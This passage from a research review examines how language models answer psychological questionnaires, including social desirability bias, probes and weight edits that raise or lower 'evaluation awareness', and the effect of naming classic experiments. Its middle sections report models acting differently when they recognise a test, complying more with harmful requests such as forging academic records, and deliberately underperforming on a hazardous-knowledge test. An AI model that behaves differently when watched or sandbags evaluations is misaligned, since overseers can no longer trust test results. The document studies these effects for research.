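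Salecha and colleagues used two altered versions of the questionnaire to test whether acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of content, explained the change in scores. When they worded every item so that agreement raised the trait score, GPT-4's average change was 0.76 points, about the same as on the standard version (0.81). When they reverse-coded every item, the change fell to 0.38 points, or 0.54 human standard deviations. They conclude that acquiescence cannot explain the whole effect, which seems right because acquiescence alone would have lowered the scores for the admired traits on the reversed version.

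The reason the change halved is less clear. Suppose a larger batch raises GPT-4's agreeableness score by *d* points through social desirability, and also raises its agreement with every item by *a* points. Positively worded items then show a change of *d* + *a*, and reverse-coded items show *d* − *a*. For neuroticism, agreement works against the admired answer, which weakens the contrast in the average but doesn't remove it as long as the other four traits go the other way. With changes of 0.76 and 0.38, the part due to social desirability averages (0.76 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.57 points.

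But if growing acquiescence were the full explanation, the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, would show a shift between 0.38 and 0.76. The actual shift was 0.81, so growing acquiescence may be part of the explanation but cannot be all of it. Something particular to the fully reversed version probably also reduced its shift.

The wording of the reversed items may explain why scores shifted less on them. The reversed version added negations, which models may sometimes misread, and misreadings pull an average toward the middle of the scale. Denying a bad quality may also sound less admirable than claiming a good one. Salecha and colleagues note that reverse-coded items behave somewhat differently from positive ones in human data as well. The smaller shift may therefore mean that reversal removes a distortion, or only that it makes the test less sensitive overall.

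### What a one-item score measures

These comparisons all treat the answer to an item asked on its own as the neutral baseline. GPT-4's scores on such items range from 2.87 to 3.64, suspiciously close to 3, the middle of the scale. A respondent can reach 3 on a personality scale by being moderate, by choosing 3 every time, or by agreeing equally with opposite statements.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer a way to tell these apart. They gave a 300-item Big Five test to 56 models, with every item in a fresh context, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. They describe each response as

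response = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the level of the trait, and *k* is +1 for a normally worded item and −1 for a reverse-coded one. The term *b* is a response bias, meaning a pull toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. If F is a respondent's average rating on normal items and R the average on reverse-coded ones, before any recoding, then the estimates are

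trait = *m* + (F − R)/2  and  bias = (F + R)/2 − *m*

If a model rates statements about being stressed and statements about being relaxed both at 4 on a five-point scale, its neuroticism score is 3, which looks average, but it has a bias of +1 towards agreement. A second model that rates the stressed statements at 2 and the relaxed ones at 4 has a neuroticism score of 2 and no bias. Only the second score is evidence of how the model describes itself.

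F and R correlate negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits) but positively across the 56 models (+0.61 to +0.81). Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The models' estimated trait levels clustered around the midpoint for every trait.

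This suggests another explanation for the batch-size result. If models mostly ignore an item's content when it appears alone, adding items may help them respond to the content, which would move their scores away from 3. Because training pushes chat models to describe themselves as friendly and calm, this shift would look just like socially desirable responding. The naming condition also fits this explanation, because the label helps the model interpret the item.

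This interpretation has its own gaps. Meyer and colleagues did not vary batch size, and the ten proprietary models in their sample showed less response bias than the open ones, so GPT-4's ratings of items presented alone may have reflected the items' content more than most models' ratings did. A variance figure also cannot reveal a shift common to all the models. Salecha and colleagues deposited their raw model conversations in a public archive, so anyone could test the interpretation by computing the trait and bias estimates at each batch size. If the bias shrinks and the trait estimates become more extreme as batches grow, the models are reading the items better, though that would not rule out socially desirable responding as well.

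*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated testing yields stable information about which model gave the answers, although less reliably across languages. This doesn't directly contradict Meyer and colleagues, since a bias toward one end of the scale can also be a stable feature of a model.

### Repetitions and other questionnaires

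No published study appears to have repeated the Big Five batch-size experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is O'Malley's (2026) *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, which tested four OpenAI models from 2024 in April 2025. Two of them, o1-mini and o1, were early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering.

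O'Malley compared one item per prompt with the whole questionnaire in one prompt, 100 times for each combination. The questionnaires covered anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), hazardous drinking (AUDIT) and healthy living (FANTASTIC). High scores are bad on the first three and good on the last. The arrows run from the one-item score to the whole-questionnaire score:

| Questionnaire | Published human average | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
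|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | About 3 of 21 | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 |
| Depression | About 3 of 27 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 |
| Drinking | 3.8 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 |
| Healthy living | 73.9 of 100 | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the score moved significantly toward the more respectable end. GPT-4o's drinking score hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini's rose when the model saw all the questions. Among the models, o1's scores shifted least on anxiety and depression but most on drinking, so model size does not predict the effect, and no single correction would remove it.

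O'Malley regards socially desirable responding as the simplest explanation but says that his design cannot establish it. Longer prompts may instead shift a model into a more clinical register, or answers to single items may move toward the middle of the scale because the model lacks context. The depression scores closely fit the second of these alternatives. The midpoint of the scale is 13.5, and with one item per prompt GPT-4o averaged 13.50 and o1 averaged 13.52. O'Malley points out that the drinking scores don't fit it, because the GPT-4o models started near the bottom of the scale.

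O'Malley supports his explanation with the single-item naming condition of Salecha and colleagues, in which a model answered a personality test as itself. His own models answered as "a random member of the public", so they may instead have simulated the public better when they saw the full questionnaire. That would produce almost the same table as a model that shifted its answers towards good health. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the whole-questionnaire score was closer to the published human average than the one-item score was, although the margin was very small in the reversed case, GPT-4o mini on drinking. The published averages are only a rough guide because they come from specific populations and are themselves self-reports. Still, the single-item answers implied moderate to severe depression, which a random member of the public does not usually have.

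Other studies give models a whole test without a one-item comparison, so they can show whether a model's profile is flattering but not whether recognition made it so. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness against 3.55 for people, 4.27 on agreeableness against 3.66, and 2.11 on neuroticism against 3.04. GPT-4o had much the same profile. The exception was extraversion, which people also admire but on which neither model scored higher than people did. GPT-5 averaged 3.10 and people 3.18.

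Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) report a larger exception in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*. They gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, covering anxiety, depression, hostility, narcissism and other dark traits as well as ordinary personality. Each prompt contained a complete questionnaire. Neuroticism was high in almost all the models, so seeing a whole test does not always produce flattering answers. The anxiety and depression scores varied most from run to run, while the broad personality scores were very stable.

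Fedorinina and colleagues used a different language, prompt and set of models from the earlier work. They also did not vary batch size, so each model might have scored even higher if given the items one at a time. Their result does show that a model which sees a complete psychological test does not always present itself as calm.

### Training and the admired answer

Eichstaedt suspects that models picked up the behaviour from human text and that reinforcement learning from human feedback strengthened it. In this late stage of training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He adds that nobody trained the models to answer personality surveys in any particular way.

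Comparing models before and after this later training allows a partial test. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models a Big Five test adapted for language models. Where they could compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version, the tuning had shifted scores toward the admired traits. Four of the five traits also correlated at 0.92 or above, which made them practically one scale. A single dimension running from bad to good would produce this pattern, though answering without regard to what the items say can also make separate traits move together.

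*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* uses a rewritten values test to connect this training with cues in the wording. In four pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the share of variation that the targeted value explained from 42% to 61% on the original items. On the rewritten items, which made the value less obvious, the share stayed at 45%. Tuning seems to have made the answers depend more on the value being measured, but only where the wording made that value obvious. However, there were only four pairs, and the researchers found no consistent pattern of this kind on the personality test, the type of questionnaire that Salecha and colleagues used.

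Models can identify the socially desirable answer. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable 100 personality statements would be in an adult, in preparation for a forced-choice test. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. A model with this ability may give the desirable answer in response to the item alone, without recognising that it is being tested.

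Attitude surveys provide some evidence for that. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) used vignettes, which are short descriptions of a person or situation that vary several attributes at once. Researchers use them on people partly because they disguise the purpose of the study. Someone who would never admit to disliking an ethnic group may still give a lower rating to a described member of that group. In one of the paper's four experiments, people and models judged how close they could imagine being to a person, given details such as country of origin, religion, gender and employment. The German respondents rated Muslims and unemployed people lower. Some of the 11 models reversed the preference on religion or nationality, for example by rating people from Syria above people from Poland. Several models also rated men significantly below women, by up to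 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, while the human respondents showed no significant difference.

Weeber and colleagues found the tendency particularly strong in instruction-tuned models, and on attributes such as race and gender that standard bias tests often cover. Biases against marginalised groups persisted on tasks that drew less attention to the groups. They suspect that merely mentioning such a group triggers the socially acceptable answer, whatever the context. If so, a vignette that hides a study's purpose from people would still trigger that answer in a model, because it mentions the group.

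## How recognition of a test is measured and manipulated

Salecha and colleagues asked models to identify a personality survey in a separate step, so the study could not show whether the models had recognised it while filling it in. Most research on that question comes from AI safety, where researchers usually call test awareness "evaluation awareness". Developers test a model before release to see whether it will deceive people or help with crimes, and the results mean little if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers look for recognition by asking the model, counting its unprompted remarks about being tested, or training a classifier on its internal activity.

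### Asking the model

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first dedicated benchmark for test recognition. Nine leading models had to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carries out a task with tools, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). People still did better overall, scoring about 0.92 according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026).

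Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.83, the model would put about one pair in six in the wrong order. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), clues that a transcript was a test included testing vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

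Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They added a closed question to each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from ordinary use, and repeated this with up to five different questions. A transcript's score is the share of questions the model answered with "test". AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The transcripts and questions differ from those of Needham and colleagues, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is not a reliable measure of progress.

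How often a model appears to recognize a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. For transcripts from tests built out of realistic programming and office work, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% of the time when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, because a practical task can also serve as a test item. Li and colleagues also found that questions chosen for one model could work badly for another, so they selected a separate set for each.

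The style of a transcript can also mislead a model. Every model that judged the real-use transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

A more basic difficulty is that the question itself suggests a test. AUROC partly protects against this influence because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a real transcript would score 0.4 and a test transcript 0.6 without the influence. If the question adds 0.2 to both, the test transcript still ranks higher. But if it adds 0.3 to the real transcript, because that transcript is ambiguous, and only 0.05 to the test transcript, the scores become 0.70 and 0.65 and the order reverses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking cannot rule out this influence.

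They treat the result as an upper limit on how often a model recognises a test unprompted, reasoning that a model which can't recognise one when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This reasoning assumes the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked. A high score for classifying finished conversations also doesn't show that a model recognises a test while taking it.

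### Counting unprompted remarks

Researchers can avoid the leading question by searching a model's reasoning or answers for remarks about being tested. In an early example, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that an out-of-place sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Researchers now usually use a second model to check the text for such remarks.

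The rates of test awareness that developers and their outside testers publish mostly come from monitoring the model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about tests in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal its developers would not approve. They also cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's published report on testing the model, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, note that Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also document test awareness. They describe a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that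 the results would not be reliable.

Measured rates of test awareness depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as a remark about being tested. Two studies measured the same open model, Qwen3-32B. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found signs of test awareness in 22.9% of the model's responses to harmful requests of their own and 13.0% of its responses to those from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Heidari and colleagues found them in 5.3% of its responses to an honesty test. They told the judging model to choose the lower category when in doubt. They also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so they would have missed any remark that came later.

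These studies count some remarks that are only loosely about tests. "The user might be testing my boundaries" can refer to a mischievous customer as easily as to a researcher. The studies probably miss recognition more often than they overcount it, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research found that models without written reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, though they did not obviously behave as if unaware. A low rate of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to recognise a test.

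A persona may also affect how readily a model comments on being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), Brennan and Cheong built 17 characters on the same underlying model and gave each the same 15 prompts on subjects such as ethical judgement and self-doubt. The characters often recognised the evaluation. A sceptical character, written to be wary of exploitation, was the most vocal. It complained of a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". By the later prompts it speculated that the test was about whether its advice changed from one scenario to another. This was close to the truth, since Brennan and Cheong wanted to measure consistency across situations, among other things.

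This evidence is anecdotal so far. Each character answered each item once, in one continuous conversation, and the remarks intensified as the prompts accumulated. That accumulation was the same for every character, so it does not by itself explain why one remarked more than the others. With a single run, however, the difference could be chance, and Brennan and Cheong report no rates. Even if the difference replicates, a wary character may simply be more likely to mention something the others also recognize, in which case the persona would change the rate of remarks without changing recognition.

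### Training a probe on internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers can use one to look for signs that the model recognizes a test, without asking it or waiting for it to mention the test. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for most commercial models.

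Heidari and colleagues built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one is framed as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. Write a(x) for the activations at the last token of prompt x. The average difference within the pairs gives a direction v, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction:

v = average of [a(real) − a(test)]

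score(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

As a toy example with two activations instead of thousands, let v / |v| be (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (1, 2) scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and one with activations (2, −1) scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the second prompt is more test-like.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using six sets of examples at each of the model's 80 layers, for a total of 480 probes. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.829 at telling test prompts from real ones. For further work, they chose one that scored 0.816 because it transferred best to other data. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. The margin over these controls is convincing, although the scores are slightly inflated because they picked the best layer using the same dataset on which they report the results.

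In four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception, the chosen probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. But it also misclassified some requests from real users as test-like, especially mathematical questions that resembled benchmark problems.

That error points to a general weakness of probes. Test questions usually have a rigid format and real requests usually do not, so a probe can learn to detect only the format. Devbunova separated format from testing in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She had another model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, for instance with four lettered options, and added test items that read like conversation. She then compared a probe trained in the usual way with one trained on all four combinations of purpose and format.

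| Prompts | Usual probe: classified as a test | Balanced probe: classified as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to the format of the prompts. Rewriting real requests in formal, academic language had practically no effect on it, which suggests it was detecting the rigid layout of test items rather than their tone. The balanced probe looks much better, but it may partly have learned to tell two datasets apart, because the conversational test items came from a collection of scripted dialogues and the real requests from a collection of chatbot logs.

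This problem especially affects questionnaires, because a Likert item has as rigid a format as an exam question. A format-sensitive probe may detect a test when a user has only pasted in a customer survey and wants help completing it. The probe may also miss recognition when a researcher rewrites a personality item as casual prose, even though the model can still tell what the item measures.

Probes have also shown how much a question can disturb the state it asks about. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four mood-like states, such as happy versus sad, in eight small and medium-sized models. They took readings during 800 conversations and again after asking the model to rate the state from 0 to 9. Compared with an ordinary next message, the rating question moved the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's previous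 response moved them just as far, so the shift was not due to the question's subject. The ratings correlated much more closely with the readings taken after the question than with those taken before it. The study measured moods rather than test awareness, but it seems quite possible that a question about testing also changes what it is supposed to measure.

### How far probes and remarks agree

Heidari and colleagues applied both measures to six open models. In every model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of test awareness, and the models were hardly more likely to mention being tested on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. The rank correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 in every model and at every layer.

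That correlation is less damning than it looks, because rare remarks limit how high it can go. If a share p of the responses contain a remark, and the probe ranks every one of them above all the rest, the rank correlation is only

√(3p(1 − p))

In Qwen3-32B, 5.3% of responses contained a remark about being tested, so the correlation could be at most about 0.39. The measured correlation was 0.188, compared with up to 0.134 for random directions. In Nemotron3-49B, only 0.17% of responses contained such a remark, which lowers the maximum to about 0.07. Qwen3-32B was one of two models, out of six, whose correlation exceeded that of random directions. The data are therefore consistent with a modest link in some models, but they provide little evidence about models that almost never comment.

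The two measures developed roughly in parallel during training. Heidari and colleagues examined successive versions of the Olmo3 models and found that the base versions already separated tests from real use to some degree. Both the separation and the rate of remarks rose when the developers trained the models on example answers. In the smaller model, remarks rose from 0.5% to 3.7% of responses.

### Changing the internal signal

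If a model refuses harmful requests more often when its reasoning mentions a test, recognising the test may have caused the refusals. But a blatantly harmful request could also cause both the mention of a test and the refusal, even if recognition has no effect of its own. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can do so by keeping the request the same and changing only the model's internal signal of being tested, so that the request cannot explain any change in behaviour.

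Abdelnabi and Salem did this with three open reasoning models. They wrote 2,587 harmful requests in two versions each, one mentioning a plausible website and the other an obviously fictitious one. Before any intervention, the model QwQ-32B carried out 16.4% of the requests where its reasoning showed test awareness and 38.8% of those where it did not. Abdelnabi and Salem suspected that the requests in the second group were less harmful, so an intervention was needed to tell whether test awareness itself made the model more careful.

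They trained a probe to tell passages of reasoning that mentioned a test from passages that did not, which it did with 93–95% accuracy. Then they found the 800 rows of the model's weights that were best aligned with the probe's direction m and changed each row w:

new w = w + αm

A positive α strengthens the signal and a negative α weakens it. QwQ-32B showed test awareness in 17.7% of its responses to the website requests with the signal unchanged, 0.8% with it weakened and 57.9% with it strengthened.

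To test whether behaviour also changed, the study used 150 new pairs of harmful requests that told the model to use a document-making tool. In one pair, one request asked for a fake academic record from Stanford University and the other asked for one from "Test University". A model counted as complying if it called the tool.

| Model | Institution in the request | Signal weakened | Model unchanged | Signal strengthened |
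|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

Strengthening the signal made QwQ-32B comply more, the opposite of what the simple comparison suggested. The distilled DeepSeek model behaved the same way. In Qwen3-32B, weakening the signal roughly doubled compliance with requests about real institutions, so the signal seems to have been reducing compliance in that model. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that whether test awareness raises or lowers compliance depends on the model.

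The Qwen3-32B results are harder to interpret. If the signal suppressed compliance, strengthening it should have reduced compliance, but the rate rose slightly. The weakening changes were also allowed to be up to five times as large as the strengthening ones, and a large change to a model's weights may make it refuse less often even if the change does not affect its recognition of tests. The table compares each altered model only with the unaltered one. Adding a model altered by the same amount in an unrelated direction would show how much of the difference comes from altering the weights at all.

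Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it matters to include an unrelated feature as a control. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do badly in a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to restore the lost accuracy by adding directions to its activations. The direction from their test-awareness probe recovered less than 5% of the loss. Other internal features related to deception or testing recovered up to 25%, but an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. Telling the model in a plain sentence that it was in real use recovered 83%. The probe may have failed because the model was following an instruction to do badly, which doesn't require recognising a test.

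The effect on compliance also appeared only in requests that involved a tool. On the website requests and on HarmBench, the intervention greatly changed how often the models mentioned tests, but Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in how often they complied. They think the judging model may have been too unreliable to detect a change in long answers. Heidari and colleagues likewise made models mention tests more often by adding a probe's direction to the activations, but did not measure any other behaviour. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also support the causal claim, and Li and colleagues cite them as showing that altering such signals changes behaviour relevant to safety.

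### Test awareness while answering a questionnaire

None of these studies measured test awareness and answers to a survey questionnaire in the same runs. Brennan and Cheong came fairly close because they took the remarks and the answers from the same conversations, but their prompts asked for advice and information. Martorell and Bianchi recorded internal activity and numerical ratings together, but they studied moods. The claim that a model gives a more flattering personality profile *because* it has recognised the test therefore depends on the indirect evidence from Salecha and colleagues.

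The safety results do not predict which way questionnaire answers would move. In QwQ-32B, the intervention that made the model mention tests more often also made it treat more scenarios as fictitious, so it may have complied because it thought the forged document was harmless. Rating "I get stressed out easily" harms nobody whether or not the situation is real, so believing the situation is fictitious would not give the model the same reason to change its answer.

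The measures would also need adapting. Counting a model's remarks about being tested works only if the model writes out its reasoning, and doing so can change the rating. A model asked whether a Likert item comes from a test is likely to say "yes" for nearly every item, and a measure that hardly varies cannot explain why some answers shift more than others. A "yes" also would not show whether the model knows what the item measures or which answer people admire.

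A researcher could learn more by intervening on an open model while it rates items about stress, weakening its internal signal of being tested and, as a control, unrelated directions of equal size in its activations. If recognizing the test produces the calm profile, the ratings should shift toward more stress only when the test signal is weakened.

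## Naming the experiment or revealing the expected answer

Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey changed its scores, but it still had to infer which answers people admire. The name of a famous experiment can reveal more, because textbooks describe how participants in the classic studies behaved, and a model trained on such descriptions may link the name to a particular result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tests how such a name affects a model's answers.

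The benchmark in that paper, PsyAgentBench, adapts classic psychology experiments for language models. It runs each experiment with every combination of three settings:

- *Name*: the prompt either names the experiment or presents the same task as routine.
- *Content*: the task is either the textbook version or a version with the same structure and invented content, which the model is unlikely to have met in training.
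- *Persona*: the model has no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

### One conformity trial

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Participants repeated the wrong answer on roughly a third of those trials.

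A trial in Bose's version runs as follows, with invented lengths:

1. The system prompt gives the persona, if there is one. It then either tells the model that it is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or describes an ordinary group task.
2. The task presents a reference line of 15 units and comparison lines A, B and C of 12, 15 and 18 units.
3. A shared transcript shows the answers of five other participants, whose lines come from a script. All five have chosen C.
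4. The model answers in a fixed format.
5. A program counts C as conformity and logs any refusal separately.

In the invented version, the model matches strings of symbols instead of lines.

### What the name changed

Bose ran the conformity test on three open models, with 120 trials per condition. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B conformed in less than 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed under the blind prompt, but under the named prompt it conformed in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% of trials with symbols.

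Only gpt-oss-120B took the other four tests. In the framing test, the model chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble, described either as gains (such as lives saved) or as losses. The score is the share of sure choices under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording. In the anchoring test, the model sees a number before giving an estimate. The score is 0 if the number has no influence and 1 if the estimate repeats it. The sunk-cost test measures how much more often the model continues a failing project when it has already invested in it. In the minimal-group test, the model divides points between members of two arbitrary groups, and the most striking result was how often it refused.

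These are the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona:

| Measure | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | About 37% |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | About 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 | About 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | About 0.35 |
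| Refusals, minimal groups | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | – |

As with conformity, the model showed the framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. Under the blind prompt, it nearly always chose the sure option, whether the choice was worded as gains or losses. Under the named prompt, with the textbook scenario, it chose the sure option in 99.4% of trials worded as gains and 37.5% of those worded as losses.

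Naming anchoring bias hardly changed the anchoring score. The invented quantities are weak evidence of this, because the blind score was already close to 1 and had almost no room to rise. Bose adds that the anchor is the only information available on such questions, and using it may be perfectly sensible. The factual questions are a better test, and their score was zero with or without the name.

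The sunk-cost scenarios state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective, which may leave the model little to decide. But the right answer was at least as obvious in the conformity test, and the model still gave a wrong one.

In the minimal-group test, naming the study raised refusals when groups were based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, and lowered them when groups had nonsense names and were assigned by a coin flip. Bose suggests that in the second case the name showed that the exercise was harmless. Either persona cut refusals to 4.4% or less. Comparisons of favouritism between these conditions are unreliable because each condition lost a different share of its answers. The program at first classified the refusals as unreadable output because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

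The paper is a preprint by a single author, and four of the five tests used one model. Each test has only one scenario per version, so the larger framing effect on invented content may come from that particular scenario. The confidence intervals treat the answers in a condition as independent, although they are repeated answers from one model to a few items. A jump from 0% to 83.3% is much too large to be explained by this dependence between answers, but the two Llama models did not show the jump, and its size in other models is unknown.

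### Four explanations for the effect of a name

The model does not seem to have misjudged the lines. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it identified the correct line and then overrode it, in one case explaining that it was following the group's consensus. That leaves at least four explanations:

- The model infers what the experimenter expects and complies, like Orne's good subject.
- It recalls the published result and repeats it.
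- It has learned a general script for such experiments, for example that answers in a framing experiment differ between gains and losses.
- The name acts as an instruction. A prompt that contains the word "conformity" comes close to asking for it.

One of the results from Llama 3.3 70B fits recall best. With the named prompt and the agreeable persona, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% of trials with symbols. The Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbols even without a group, which complicates the comparison. Under the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of trials with lines and 85.8% with symbols, a much smaller drop than recall of an experiment about lines would predict. Its framing results are even harder to explain by recall, because the effect was larger on the invented scenario than on the famous one, whereas a general script could apply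 to both.

An instruction hidden in the name would easily explain the conformity result. It explains framing less well, because the name of that effect doesn't indicate which option to choose under which wording, so the model must already know something about the usual result. And if a name were enough of an instruction, naming anchoring should have changed at least a few of the factual estimates, and naming sunk costs should have led the model to continue at least a few failing projects.

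Those null results are equally hard to explain by inferred expectations or by a general script. Either explanation must also account for why naming the experiment can override an obvious line judgment but not a known fact.

Results from the disagreeable persona are weak evidence that expectations matter. Under this persona, naming the framing experiment reversed the effect, to −0.319 on the textbook scenario and −0.456 on the invented one. Defying an experimenter requires knowing which result she expects, whereas simple recall would produce the usual result. But a general script combined with a contrarian persona would also produce a reversal, and the invented scenario already scored −0.144 under the blind prompt, which gave the model no name to react against. Bose treats the persona as an instruction sentence, not as a simulated trait, and notes that its wording overlaps with the behaviour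 under study.

The Llama results fit the distinction that Corneille and Lush draw between knowing a hypothesis and being motivated to act on it. Both models' training data very probably included the Asch experiment, yet naming it had no effect on its own. Llama 3.3 70B conformed when it was also given the agreeable persona, which may have supplied the motivation. However, the published comparison for that persona covers only prompts that name the experiment, and a model instructed to value group harmony might conform without the name.

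### A deliberately wrong name

Bose proposes giving a task the wrong name, such as calling the conformity test a study of anchoring, but has not yet done so. If gpt-oss-120B still followed the group, the word "conformity" could not be the reason, and the model would have to be identifying the experiment from the task itself and the cue that it was in a psychology study. If conformity fell to zero, the particular name would be responsible. That result would not show whether the model treated the name as an instruction or used it to infer what answer was expected, because both depend on the name.

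Combining the experiment's real name with a surprising prediction would help distinguish a model that responds to the name from one that tries to satisfy the experimenter. Suppose the prompt reads, "This is a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. We predict that language models will ignore the group." A model that repeats the published result, or treats "conformity" as an instruction, should still follow the group, while a model that tries to satisfy the experimenter should not. Ignoring the group would still be slightly ambiguous, since a model could also read the prediction as an instruction.

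The nearest existing experiment keeps a famous name and changes the task underneath it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose to cooperate with the other or defect. Each shortens his own sentence by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the outcomes of the two choices, so that mutual defection brought one year in prison and mutual cooperation brought three. A model that cooperates in the ordinary game for the sake of the shared outcome should now defect. This is how often two older models did so in the first round of the swapped game:

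| Prompt | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Omits the name, keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 35% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Neutral wording, with choices X and Y | 100% | 70% | 75% | 90% |

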